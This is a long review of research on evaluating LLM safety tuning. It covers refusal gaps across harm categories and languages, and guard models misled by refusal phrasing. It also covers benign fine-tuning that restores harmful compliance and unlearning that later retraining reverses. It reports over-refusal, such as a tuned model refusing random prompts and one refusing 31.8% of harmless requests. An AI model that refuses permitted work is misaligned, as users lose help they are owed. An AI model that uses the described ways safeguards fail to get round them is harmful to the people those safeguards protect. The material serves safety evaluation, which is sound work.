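Counts of training examples also mislead because many examples don't teach the model what their labels suggest. Kumar and colleagues found that the preferred answer was itself unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they checked. Annotators had marked the safer of two answers, and often both were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, an older public dataset from Anthropic, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" there often meant less helpful. The team's filter kept only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, since Tran and colleagues counted examples before cleaning and Kumar and colleagues counted them afterward.

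Tran and colleagues cleaned the data much more lightly, removing the pairs in which MD-Judge gave the rejected answer a clearly higher safety score than the preferred one. They removed 577 of 26,872 pairs, about 2%. With the same training settings, safety on adult content rose markedly.

However, cleaning the data did not improve the balance between safety and helpfulness. When the team plotted safety against helpfulness for models trained at various strengths, the cleaned and uncleaned datasets generally produced the same curve. Cleaning had moved the model to a different point on that curve, which stronger training on the full dataset could also have reached.

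Safety tuning also gave the model a general bias toward refusing. Words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" became more likely at the start of an answer, even when the prompt was a random string of words. The bias remained after the team deleted nearly 2,000 examples whose answers began with such words. So the same kind of training made a model too ready to refuse in general but still left it weak on adult content. It helped to estimate the bias from random prompts and subtract it while the model wrote its answers. This raised the share of comparisons that the model won on helpfulness from 59% to 67%, with little loss of safety.

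### Gaps inside a category

Broad categories can hide failures, just as an overall average does. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) groups its safety results into four categories: illicit, erotic, hate and sensitive information. Readers can see that one training method beat another, but not whether the model handles fraud as well as it handles drugs.

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) shows that refusals can vary widely within a single area of harm. The study tested five open models on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas and measured how often the models gave substantive answers to requests for harmful help. The rate ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance. Within labor abuses, it ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84.4% for monitoring workers. The area of harm accounted for 36% of the variation in the results, differences between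 scenarios in the same area for 26%, and the choice of model for only 15%.

Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed a similar pattern at much lower levels. They gave harmful help most often on scientific fraud, at an average rate of 16.4%, and surveillance, at 9.4%. Four of the five gave none on trafficking, corruption, elections or environmental crime. Bugaud accessed these models through a commercial coding product, whose own filters may have blocked some answers.

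Models refused most reliably where dedicated criminal laws exist. Bugaud chose the seven areas partly because they differ in whether they have such laws, and he lists other possible explanations for the pattern, including how often each subject appears in training data. Employers can legally monitor workers in many places, so some of the 84.4% may reflect a developer's policy. A coverage check can find blind spots only by comparing refusals with a written policy, and that policy has to be as detailed as the test.

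The numbers for narrow categories are less certain because 20 scenarios include only a few for each subtopic. The grader, Gemma 3, was also one of the models tested. A second model regraded 140 answers and agreed with Gemma 3 on 94.9% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

### Signals for particular harms

Models may fail unevenly because they process different harms differently. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for evidence of this in the internal activity of three models. For each of 11 categories, they took 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and averaged the difference in activity between the two. This gave a direction v for each category. They calculated a general harm direction in the same way from a mix of all the categories, and then subtracted the part that the two shared:

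r = v − (v · g)g

Here g is the general direction scaled to length one, and r is the signal that remains for the category. The team added r to the model's activations while it processed harmless requests, then checked whether the model now classified them as harmful or refused them.

The signals for hate and adult content made harmless requests look harmful in all three models, while several other signals had little effect. The ranking of categories by this effect was very similar across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, but the ranking by effect on refusals was less similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen2.5, the hate signal raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals 1.0% of the time. The signal for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1% of the time.

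A model can therefore detect harm without refusing, and how closely detection and refusal are linked varies by category and model. This is a good reason to run a coverage check on every model, even when a similar one has passed. The experiment can't identify which harms a model fails to refuse, because the team kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt. It also covered only three models, all of similar size, and detected refusals by searching for set phrases.

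### Refusal across languages

Some of the largest gaps in refusal rates are between languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1% of the archive, such as English and Japanese. They refused 78.9% in the middle group, which includes Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in languages that make up less than 0.1%, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

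The models still worked as assistants in the rarer languages, where they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. They could also still detect harm, since a harm direction that the team derived from the common languages separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most of the rare ones. But harmful prompts in the rare languages scored lower on this direction than those in the common languages, so they were less likely to trigger a refusal. The team built a correction that needed only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language and widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

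GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a 600-answer sample. Its errors were more often answers wrongly labeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower. An answer that doesn't refuse may still be useless, since a model that writes poor Yoruba may produce nonsense. For this reason, *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, has its graders judge safety and language quality separately.

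The three models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones vary more. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built tests in 60 languages from 200 harmful English prompts. Olmo 3.1 answered none of the English originals harmfully but 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 did worse in English, answering 13.0% of the originals harmfully and 5.3% of the translated versions. Qwen3.5 answered at most 0.5% of either set harmfully. The translated versions also changed details of the requests, so language may not explain all of the difference, but a model's English score was a poor guide to its scores in other languages.

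The team also replaced some details in the prompts with local groups, events or institutions. It reports failures that translation alone did not reveal, although the average failure rate on these localized prompts was lower for seven of the eight models. Localized prompts are therefore useful alongside translated ones but cannot replace them.

Each harmful prompt had harmless counterparts with the same sentence pattern, which showed that some models with good scores also refused many harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers but refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

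### When a guard model learns the wrong lesson

Almost all of these results depend on models as graders, and graders make systematic errors too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such error to WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models. It contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless".

Even if each label is correct, a guard trained on them can learn to treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless, instead of checking what the answer contains. Some answers express a refusal but still supply the harmful material. WildGuardMix has no such answers labeled "harmful", so it contains no examples that would correct this mistake.

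The team tested the shortcut on 282 harmful answers. WildGuard, a guard trained on this dataset, initially detected only 67.38% of them. Refusal language changed its verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.72% of all cases, which eliminated more than half of its correct detections. Control text changed the verdict in 0.71% of cases.

Other guards made the same error less often. The rate was 18.1% for the small version of Llama Guard 3 and 6.4% for the larger one. Two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, another public dataset, had rates of about 5%, close to their rates with control text. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that explain a harm, offer an alternative or redirect the conversation, which makes stock refusal phrases a less reliable clue to the label. This is consistent with the lower error rates, though the guards differ in other ways too. The team found that switching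 off a small share of existing guards' internal components cut the average error across seven models from 16.4% to 3.4%.

The shortcut matters most when the same guard is used for several tasks. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to verify refusals before adding them to their training set. In tests by Feng and colleagues, refusal language also led WildGuard to change its label from compliance to refusal for 51.5% of the harmful answers. A pipeline that relies on WildGuard could therefore store a harmful answer as a refusal, train on it, and underestimate its own coverage gap. If WildGuard then grades the finished model, it may also mislabel the harmful answers that the model learned to give from that data. Nobody has measured how often this happens in practice, and it depends on how often models combine refusal language with harmful content.

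Studies often use the same model to clean data and to grade the tuned models' answers. Tran and colleagues used MD-Judge for both, with Llama Guard 3 as a second grader, and the results were consistent. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both and compared its grades with human labels on 200 answers. It agreed with the human labels on 93%, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it labelled safe. A newer model would not necessarily have been a better grader, since Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the human labels on only 82%.

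### A procedure for judging coverage

The following check needs no access to the model's weights or training data.

1. **Write the policy in narrow categories.** List "monitoring workers" and "exploiting migrants" separately, and state which requests the model should refuse. Include harms that are legal in some places. If the model will control software or machines, test it there as well as in chat.

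2. **Test both sides of each boundary.** Give every harmful prompt a harmless counterpart on the same subject, and have people check both labels. A model that refuses both prompts has not learned where the boundary is.

3. **Repeat the test in several languages.** Include at least one that is rare on the web and those that the model's users speak. Native speakers should check the prompts and a sample of the answers, and should mark nonsense separately from refusals.

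4. **Use at least two graders from different developers.** One of them should have had no part in selecting the training data. Check that each grader works in every language, because *AfriGuard*'s makers found that up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. People should read the answers on which the graders disagree, which are often partial refusals or indirect help, according to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). They should also read some that both graders passed, since two guards can share a shortcut.

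5. **Report every category and language, with the number of prompts.** Give the gap between the best and worst category beside the average, as *aiXamine* (2026) does for its safety tests. With 68 prompts in a category, a measured failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Even a perfect score on 68 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, so a category where one failure could be serious needs many more.

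## Testing from the outside whether harmful knowledge survives safety tuning

A coverage check identifies the requests that a model refuses, but a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the answer. Suppose one model's pretraining data included hundreds of accounts of pension fraud and another's included none. After safety tuning, both give the same refusal when someone asks for help with a pension scam, so the replies alone don't show which model could have helped.

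To tell whether a model lacks harmful knowledge or just refuses to share it, a tester needs a task that the model will attempt and that only a model with the knowledge can do well. The usual choice is a multiple-choice exam. The tester can also train the model further on harmless data (benign fine-tuning). If the model then gives correct answers that the new data didn't contain, it must have known them already. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a developer's fine-tuning service, but not to the original training data.

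A correct answer on such a test shows that the model has the fact, provided guessing can't explain it. A wrong answer is less informative because it may come from missing knowledge, an unfamiliar format or general damage to the model. Measurements of the model's internal activity can help with some of these cases.

### Three measurements of the same models

Maini and colleagues used benign fine-tuning to test how long the effects of safety tuning last. They pretrained two versions of their small model with the same settings, one of them on raw web text. For the other, safety-pretrained version, they rewrote harmful pages, turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons, and marked unsafe passages with a warning tag. They then tuned both versions in nearly the same way on general dialogues and refusals, and afterward trained them on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems.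 They measured the attack success rate after each stage.

| Stage | Test | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Harmful passages to continue | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | Harmful requests from four public test sets | Near zero | Near zero |
| After school mathematics | The same requests | 38.8% | 8.4% |

Mathematics problems contain no advice on fraud or malware, so the ordinary model can't have learned its harmful answers from them. Its tendency to answer harmful requests survived safety tuning, and the refusals that hid it were fragile.

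The rate in the middle row is low, but "near zero" understates it. The paper describes the ordinary model's final rate of 38.8% as nearly four times its rate after safety tuning, which implies a starting point of about 10%. The first and last rows are also not directly comparable, because the base models continued passages and the tuned models answered requests.

An attack counts as successful when the model complies, so these rates don't show whether the answers were accurate or dangerous. The ordinary version scored 27.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, so its advice on writing malware was probably of little use. The team also trained a model only on pages that its classifiers rated harmless. After the mathematics training, this model answered somewhat more harmful requests than the ordinary version, though it should have answered fewer if attack success measured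 knowledge.

### How far the result generalizes

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found a similar pattern in a larger model. They tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on general dialogues and about 7,700 safe answers to harmful prompts. The safe answers reduced its harmfulness score from 63.3% to 3.3%. Further training on Alpaca, the public set of general instructions, raised the score to 32.3%, and training on summaries of chat conversations raised it to 29.7%.

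When the team mixed a few safety examples into the conversation summaries, making up 3% of the data, the score stayed at 2.7%. The two models had the same pretraining and safety tuning, so the difference between 29.7% and 2.7% can hardly reflect a difference in harmful knowledge. Anyone who adapts a model would do well to keep some refusals in the new data. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the new data included refusals.

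The effect doesn't always occur, even with the same mathematics problems. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four newer chat models on GSM8K and chose the version of each that was best at mathematics. The share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Across the team's experiments, safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved. A researcher who stops training early could therefore report damage that is largely absent from the model a practitioner would use. The team doesn't know why the refusals recover.

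Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement with Maini and colleagues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained only a small number of added weights and started from commercial chat models with far more extensive safety tuning. The results also depended on the choice of test questions. After the mathematics training, Llama 3.1 looked safer on one public set of harmful prompts and less safe on another, so a before-and-after comparison on a single test set is weak evidence in either direction.

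### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can also change a safety score by making the model worse at writing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same models on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers, and the smaller Qwen3 model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The team read the output of one version trained this way and found that its replies to harmful requests were mostly single characters. Llama Guard 3 had labeled many of these replies unsafe.

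The letter "C" is a useless reply to a question about explosives. Llama Guard, the model used to classify replies as safe or unsafe, had probably seen nothing like it in training, and its labels for such replies were unreliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard labeled replies unsafe when they showed only that the model lacked the ability to answer.

They recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

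perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team scored the replies with GPT-2, an old, small model, and treated high perplexity as a sign of incoherence. In their smaller Qwen3 models, harmfulness rates rose with perplexity.

Perplexity can't replace reading a model's answers, because a model that repeats one bland sentence will score well, and an unusual but correct answer may score badly. Still, a sudden jump in perplexity after fine-tuning is a good reason to read the answers before drawing conclusions about safety.

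### What multiple-choice tests can detect

Models can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question that they would refuse to answer in open-ended form. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on all 3,668 WMDP questions. The models picked the right option about as often on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on questions they always answered. A high WMDP score is therefore evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model would share that knowledge with a user. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside WMDP scores.

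WMDP is also a poor test of refusal because most of its questions don't provoke refusals. Llama refused in about 10% of its open answers and Qwen in 1.3%.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the gap between safeguarded and underlying capability widens with size across Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion weights.

### Guessing the answer without the knowledge

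WMDP scores can also overstate knowledge, because many of the questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported 42%. It also notes that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

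O'Brien and colleagues then showed three models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. The highest-scoring model probably hadn't memorized the answers, because its reported training data ended before WMDP came out. All three models chose the correct option for the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

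The team removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a harder test. Their ordinary model scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the rest. Another model, which they trained on data filtered to remove biothreat-related material, still scored 49.1% on the guessable questions. Comparing that score with the 25% expected from random guessing would wrongly suggest that the model knew a good deal about the subject.

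Another remedy is to hide the options. In the team's cloze version of the test, the model sees only the question, and the tester calculates how probable it finds each possible answer:

score(a) = (1/|a|) Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the answer's length |a| offsets the lower total probability of longer answers. The model can't compare the options with each other, so most exam tricks don't work. This method can't use the 197 questions that make no sense without their options, which leaves 1,076.

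A low score also needs checking, because the model may lack practice with exams. O'Brien and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two percentage points on the harder biology test, but the filtered model still scored roughly ten points lower, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap.

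Other multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. *BenchMarker* (2026) flagged about half of the questions across 12 common benchmarks as answerable from the options alone. Average accuracy was 84.5% on the flagged questions and 69.0% on the others. New questions on fraud or extremism are likely to have this problem too, and a tester can easily check for it by giving a model only the options.

### Unlearning as a test case

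Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. It is useful for checking all of these tests because the developer knows exactly which knowledge should be gone.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. This lowers scores on questions about that text, but scores would also fall if the model had only learned to suppress the answers.

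Researchers soon found signs of suppression. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that retraining a model on some of the removed facts brought back others. Later studies, including one by Hu and colleagues in 2025, restored removed answers with data that contained none of them. In both cases the retraining data did not include the recovered answers, so at least part of the knowledge must have remained in the model.

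More recent methods have the same weakness. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and two older ones on a 7-billion-weight model, and none withstood further training. Nearly all of the lost performance on WMDP's biology questions came back quickly. A company that keeps control of the weights can lower the score again by reapplying the unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning, but this doesn't help with a model that anyone can download and retrain.

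In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), retraining on data related to the removed subject restored the knowledge, while retraining on unrelated data did not. Training on the biology material also restored performance on the computer security questions. Biology texts don't teach computer security, so the security knowledge had presumably survived, although the training may also have restored a general ability to handle this kind of exam.

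Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a hint of the same problem when they retrained a model and tested it on 28 computer security questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other 7. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery of knowledge comes from the model regaining its ability to guess.

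The best control is a model that never had the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the unwanted data, after fine-tuning both on the same harmless data. Ideally, the retrained model doesn't recover the unwanted content. If the unlearned model does, the difference between the two is a fair estimate of what unlearning left behind. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model twice, so most studies lack this control.

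### When a model seems to resist retraining

A model whose score recovers little after retraining has not necessarily lost the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1. Two versions made with established methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Some of the others recovered little because unlearning had damaged their general behavior so badly that they would do poorly on any test, while others had barely been changed by unlearning and so had little to regain. A small recovery is therefore evidence that the knowledge is gone only if unlearning lowered the score substantially and the model still works on other subjects.

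Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, present a method that tries to remove knowledge rather than merely suppress it. They think ordinary unlearning fails because it turns weights that had no part in producing the harmful answer into suppressors. Later training easily disrupts these suppressors, and the answer returns.

Their method, FDCU, first estimates how each weight θᵢ contributes to the unwanted answer y to a prompt x:

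Aᵢ = θᵢ · ∂log p(y | x)/∂θᵢ

A positive value means that the weight supports the answer. FDCU then multiplies each proposed change by two factors:

change in θᵢ ∝ [1/(1 + αfᵢ)] · [1/(1 + βhᵢ)] · ∂L/∂θᵢ

L is the loss that unlearning tries to increase. The number fᵢ is large for weights that matter to general knowledge, so the first factor protects them. The number hᵢ is 1 if Aᵢ is zero or negative and 0 otherwise, so the second factor limits changes that could create suppressors. The team set β to 20, which cuts such changes to about a twentieth of their normal size. The paper describes a strict prohibition, but this setting still allows small changes.

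The table gives WMDP accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after retraining on a sample of the removed material. CIR is Sondej and Yang's method, and ELM and SSIUU are two other earlier methods.

| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | Computer security, before | Computer security, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% | 35.4% | 59.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 41.2% | 27.2% | 38.5% |
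| SSIUU | 33.5% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

FDCU is clearly more durable than gradient ascent, but its advantage over CIR is under one percentage point in biology, and CIR scores slightly lower in computer security after retraining. FDCU also uses CIR's training objective in this experiment, so much of its durability probably comes from CIR. General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the FDCU model scored 62.8% on MMLU, compared with 66.6% for the original Llama 3, and its perplexity stayed close to the original's.

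However, the retraining was light and updated only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues also had no control model that had never learned the material.

The biology scores are oddly low for a model that has only lost its knowledge. The FDCU model scored 31.9%, while always choosing the longest answer would score 46% and the filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored about 40% on the full biology test. The two models differ in design and training, so the comparison is rough, but FDCU may have disrupted the way Llama handles biology questions, including its ability to guess. Testing it on the harder biology questions and the cloze version would help settle this. O'Brien and colleagues ran much longer retraining tests on their filtered models, which are a better guide to the behavior of a model that never had the knowledge.

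### Choosing a test

The table below lists each test and the most likely way to misread its results. None of the tests measures whether a model's answers are accurate, so a tester who wants to know whether the answers are dangerous also needs specialists to check them.

| Test | What it can establish | Main false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Which requests the model declines | Taking a refusal for ignorance |
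| Harmful passages for a base model to continue | The model's tendencies before safety tuning | Taking harmful-sounding text for accurate information |
| The same harmful requests after benign fine-tuning | Whether refusals survive ordinary adaptation | Taking renewed compliance for proof of expertise |
| Perplexity of the replies | Whether the replies are coherent enough to grade | Taking fluent text for a correct answer |
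| Standard multiple-choice exam | Whether the model can pick out correct facts | Taking good guesses for knowledge |
| Answer options without the questions | How much of an exam score guessing can explain | Taking a low result for proof that the exam has no other flaws |
| Cloze test | Whether the model favors the correct answer without seeing the options | Taking sensitivity to an answer's wording for ignorance |
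| Retraining an unlearned model | Whether removed knowledge can return | Taking a broken model for one that has forgotten |
| The same retraining on a model that never had the knowledge | How much of the recovery is new learning | Treating a differently built model as an exact control |

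## Looking inside the model for knowledge behind a refusal

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what the model computes before it refuses. A language model passes text through a series of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of about a thousand or more numbers that the next layer updates. The model converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If a model has learned how a pension scam works but refuses to explain it, its hidden states may contain some of that knowledge.

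Traces of harmful concepts in a model's hidden states are hard to interpret. If a hidden state encodes the concept of fraud, the model may be able to plan a fraud, or it may only have classified the request as dangerous.

### The wrapper hypothesis

An influential early idea was that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities the same and adds a small change in behavior on top of them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, called this change a "wrapper". They define a model as having an ability if a simple linear readout of some layer gives the right answer, whatever the model outputs. Fine-tuning typically turns an ability f(x) from pretraining into g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

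One of their experiments used small models that counted letters in artificial strings. In pretraining, the letter to count was nearly always *a*. The team then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, in some cases on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could solve these by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one, and the models seem to have done so. When the team removed 5 to 15 neurons (computing units) from a lightly fine-tuned model, it counted *a*'s well again and got worse at counting *b*'s. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could still recover the number of *a*'s. The probe did worse on some models fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, so fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper.

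A second experiment is closer to the pension-fraud case because it includes a model that never had the ability. The team pretrained small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then used three methods to train them not to write twists. The control model's pretraining data contained no twists. The models fine-tuned with one method wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as the control.

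The team then trained all the models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the two models fine-tuned with that method (at different learning rates) wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. The control caught up by 3,000 steps. Models that behaved alike therefore differed in what they retained from pretraining.

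The individual percentages are unreliable because the samples seem to be small. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the team graded only about 16 stories for each. The prediction loss on twist stories is better evidence, and it also fell much faster in the fine-tuned models than in the control. But writing a twist is a storytelling skill, so these results don't show that a large model would retain technical facts in the same way.

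### How preference training reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a similar question in GPT-2 medium, a small, older model trained on ordinary text. They used DPO to train it to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

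To see what had changed, the team looked at the neurons in each layer. Together, a layer's neurons add this sum to a hidden state x:

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron has a key kᵢ, which determines how strongly a hidden state activates it, and a value vᵢ, which it adds in proportion to that activation. The function σ keeps the activation near zero when x and kᵢ don't match. The team trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose values pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Some of these values made swear words more likely, and others made insults more likely. Subtracting one such value from the original model's last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, so these values affect what the model writes.

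DPO barely changed the model's weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted x away from the toxic keys, so those neurons activated less. They could still produce toxic text, and Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed this ability without removing it.

This differs from the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, which often sat in a few neurons in the later layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes more thinly because it penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, three of them much larger than GPT-2 medium, and found that Lee and colleagues' explanation, based on a few toxic neurons, was incomplete. Both studies examined toxicity, which is a harmful propensity rather than knowledge, so neither shows what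 preference training does to hazardous knowledge.

### Why safety tuning mostly changes the first words

Safety tuning seems to affect the opening of an answer much more than the rest. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues described this pattern in 2024, and it became known as "shallow alignment". Bach, Nguyen and colleagues try to explain it in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026).

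In an answer to a harmful request, the next-token probabilities of a tuned Llama model diverged from those of its base model by about 1.8 at the start and by about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The divergence was calculated at each position with the same kind of sum that López-Ávila and colleagues minimized in their training.

Bach and colleagues attribute this to how training assigns credit. The loss for an answer is the sum of one prediction term per token. Changing the first token affects the prediction of every later token, so the weights that control the opening receive a training signal from many terms. A late token affects few other predictions. They also argue that signals from late tokens weaken as they pass through the computations that link those tokens to the long text before them.

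Another, simpler reason may be that once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model can predict roughly how it continues, so training has little to correct in the later words of a refusal. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that safety tuning teaches a model to start refusing but gives it little practice at stopping a harmful answer that has already begun. This could be one reason refusals are fragile under benign fine-tuning.

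The paper's evidence about what remains from the base model is weaker. The team counted "base-favored" tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the tuned model. They found about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones in harmful contexts, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Whenever two models' probabilities differ, some tokens will be more probable under each model, so a count above zero doesn't show that training was incomplete. The counts were also highest at the start of the answer, where tuning had changed the model most.

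The most common tokens the base model favored were line breaks, brackets and other formatting, and few were explicitly harmful. The comparison was between the base version of Llama 3.1 and the tuned version of Llama 3, so some differences may come from the change of version or from general chat training. Extra training aimed at these tokens reduced the success of attacks by 96 to 98%. This supports deeper safety training, but it doesn't show that the tokens contained harmful knowledge.

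### Different histories behind the same refusals

A more direct test is to give two copies of a model different histories, make them refuse equally often, and look for differences inside. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, did this with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. One copy of each model went straight to safety tuning on safe answers to 1,000 prompts. The other copy first trained on harmful answers to the same prompts, then received the same safety tuning:

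direct model = safety tuning(original model)

exposed model = safety tuning(harmful training(original model))

The team repeated the procedure three times at each size. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, both copies had an average attack success rate below 0.5% at every size, so no one could have told from the answers alone which copy had the harmful training.

To look inside, the team used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a hidden state into words. The model normally converts only its last hidden state into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The lens estimates how the state h at an earlier layer ℓ would carry through to the end, then applies the model's usual final step:

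word scores = U · norm(Jₗ h)

The matrix Jₗ is a linear approximation of what the remaining layers do, averaged over 1,000 samples of generic text. The functions norm and U are the model's own last operations. The 20 highest-scoring words roughly indicate which concepts are active at that layer.

The team collected these lists for 800 harmful prompts, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard. For each prompt, it took lists at four points in the model's answer, starting with the first word. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then labeled each word separately. It was given the prompt, the kind of hazard and the word, but not which copy or layer the word came from. In a first pass, it labeled whether the word named a concrete harmful concept relevant to the prompt. In a second pass, it assigned the word a role, such as a harmful goal, a means of achieving it, recognition of a danger or a safety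 measure. Only words labeled as harmful goals or means counted toward the final score.

For example, while an exposed 4-billion-parameter model refused a request related to deception, "phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists from the middle and later layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the refusal. The team chose this example partly because the model used the word in its answer after further harmful training, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often such matches occur.

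### How large the differences were

The exposed models had more harmful concepts in their lists at all three sizes, but the differences were small. The table shows the average number of extra harmful concepts per 20-word list, measured between 45% and 90% of the way through the layers.

| Hazard | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.025 | +0.193 | +0.071 |
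| Self-harm | +0.020 | +0.103 | +0.149 |
| Exploitation | +0.045 | +0.106 | +0.139 |
| Privacy abuse | +0.099 | +0.143 | +0.111 |
| Cyber abuse | +0.101 | +0.183 | −0.066 |
| Economic wrongdoing | +0.168 | +0.070 | +0.134 |
| Deceptive influence | +0.109 | +0.022 | +0.083 |
| Identity-targeted abuse | +0.055 | +0.029 | −0.093 |
| Average | +0.072 | +0.106 | +0.066 |

The largest average difference was 0.106, in the 4-billion-weight model, or about one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists. The difference peaked at 0.255 near the middle of that model, or about one extra harmful word in every four lists. The order of the categories was not stable across models. Physical harm had the largest difference at 4 billion weights but a slightly negative one at 0.5 billion, so an auditor could not use these results to predict which hazards would show the largest differences in another model.

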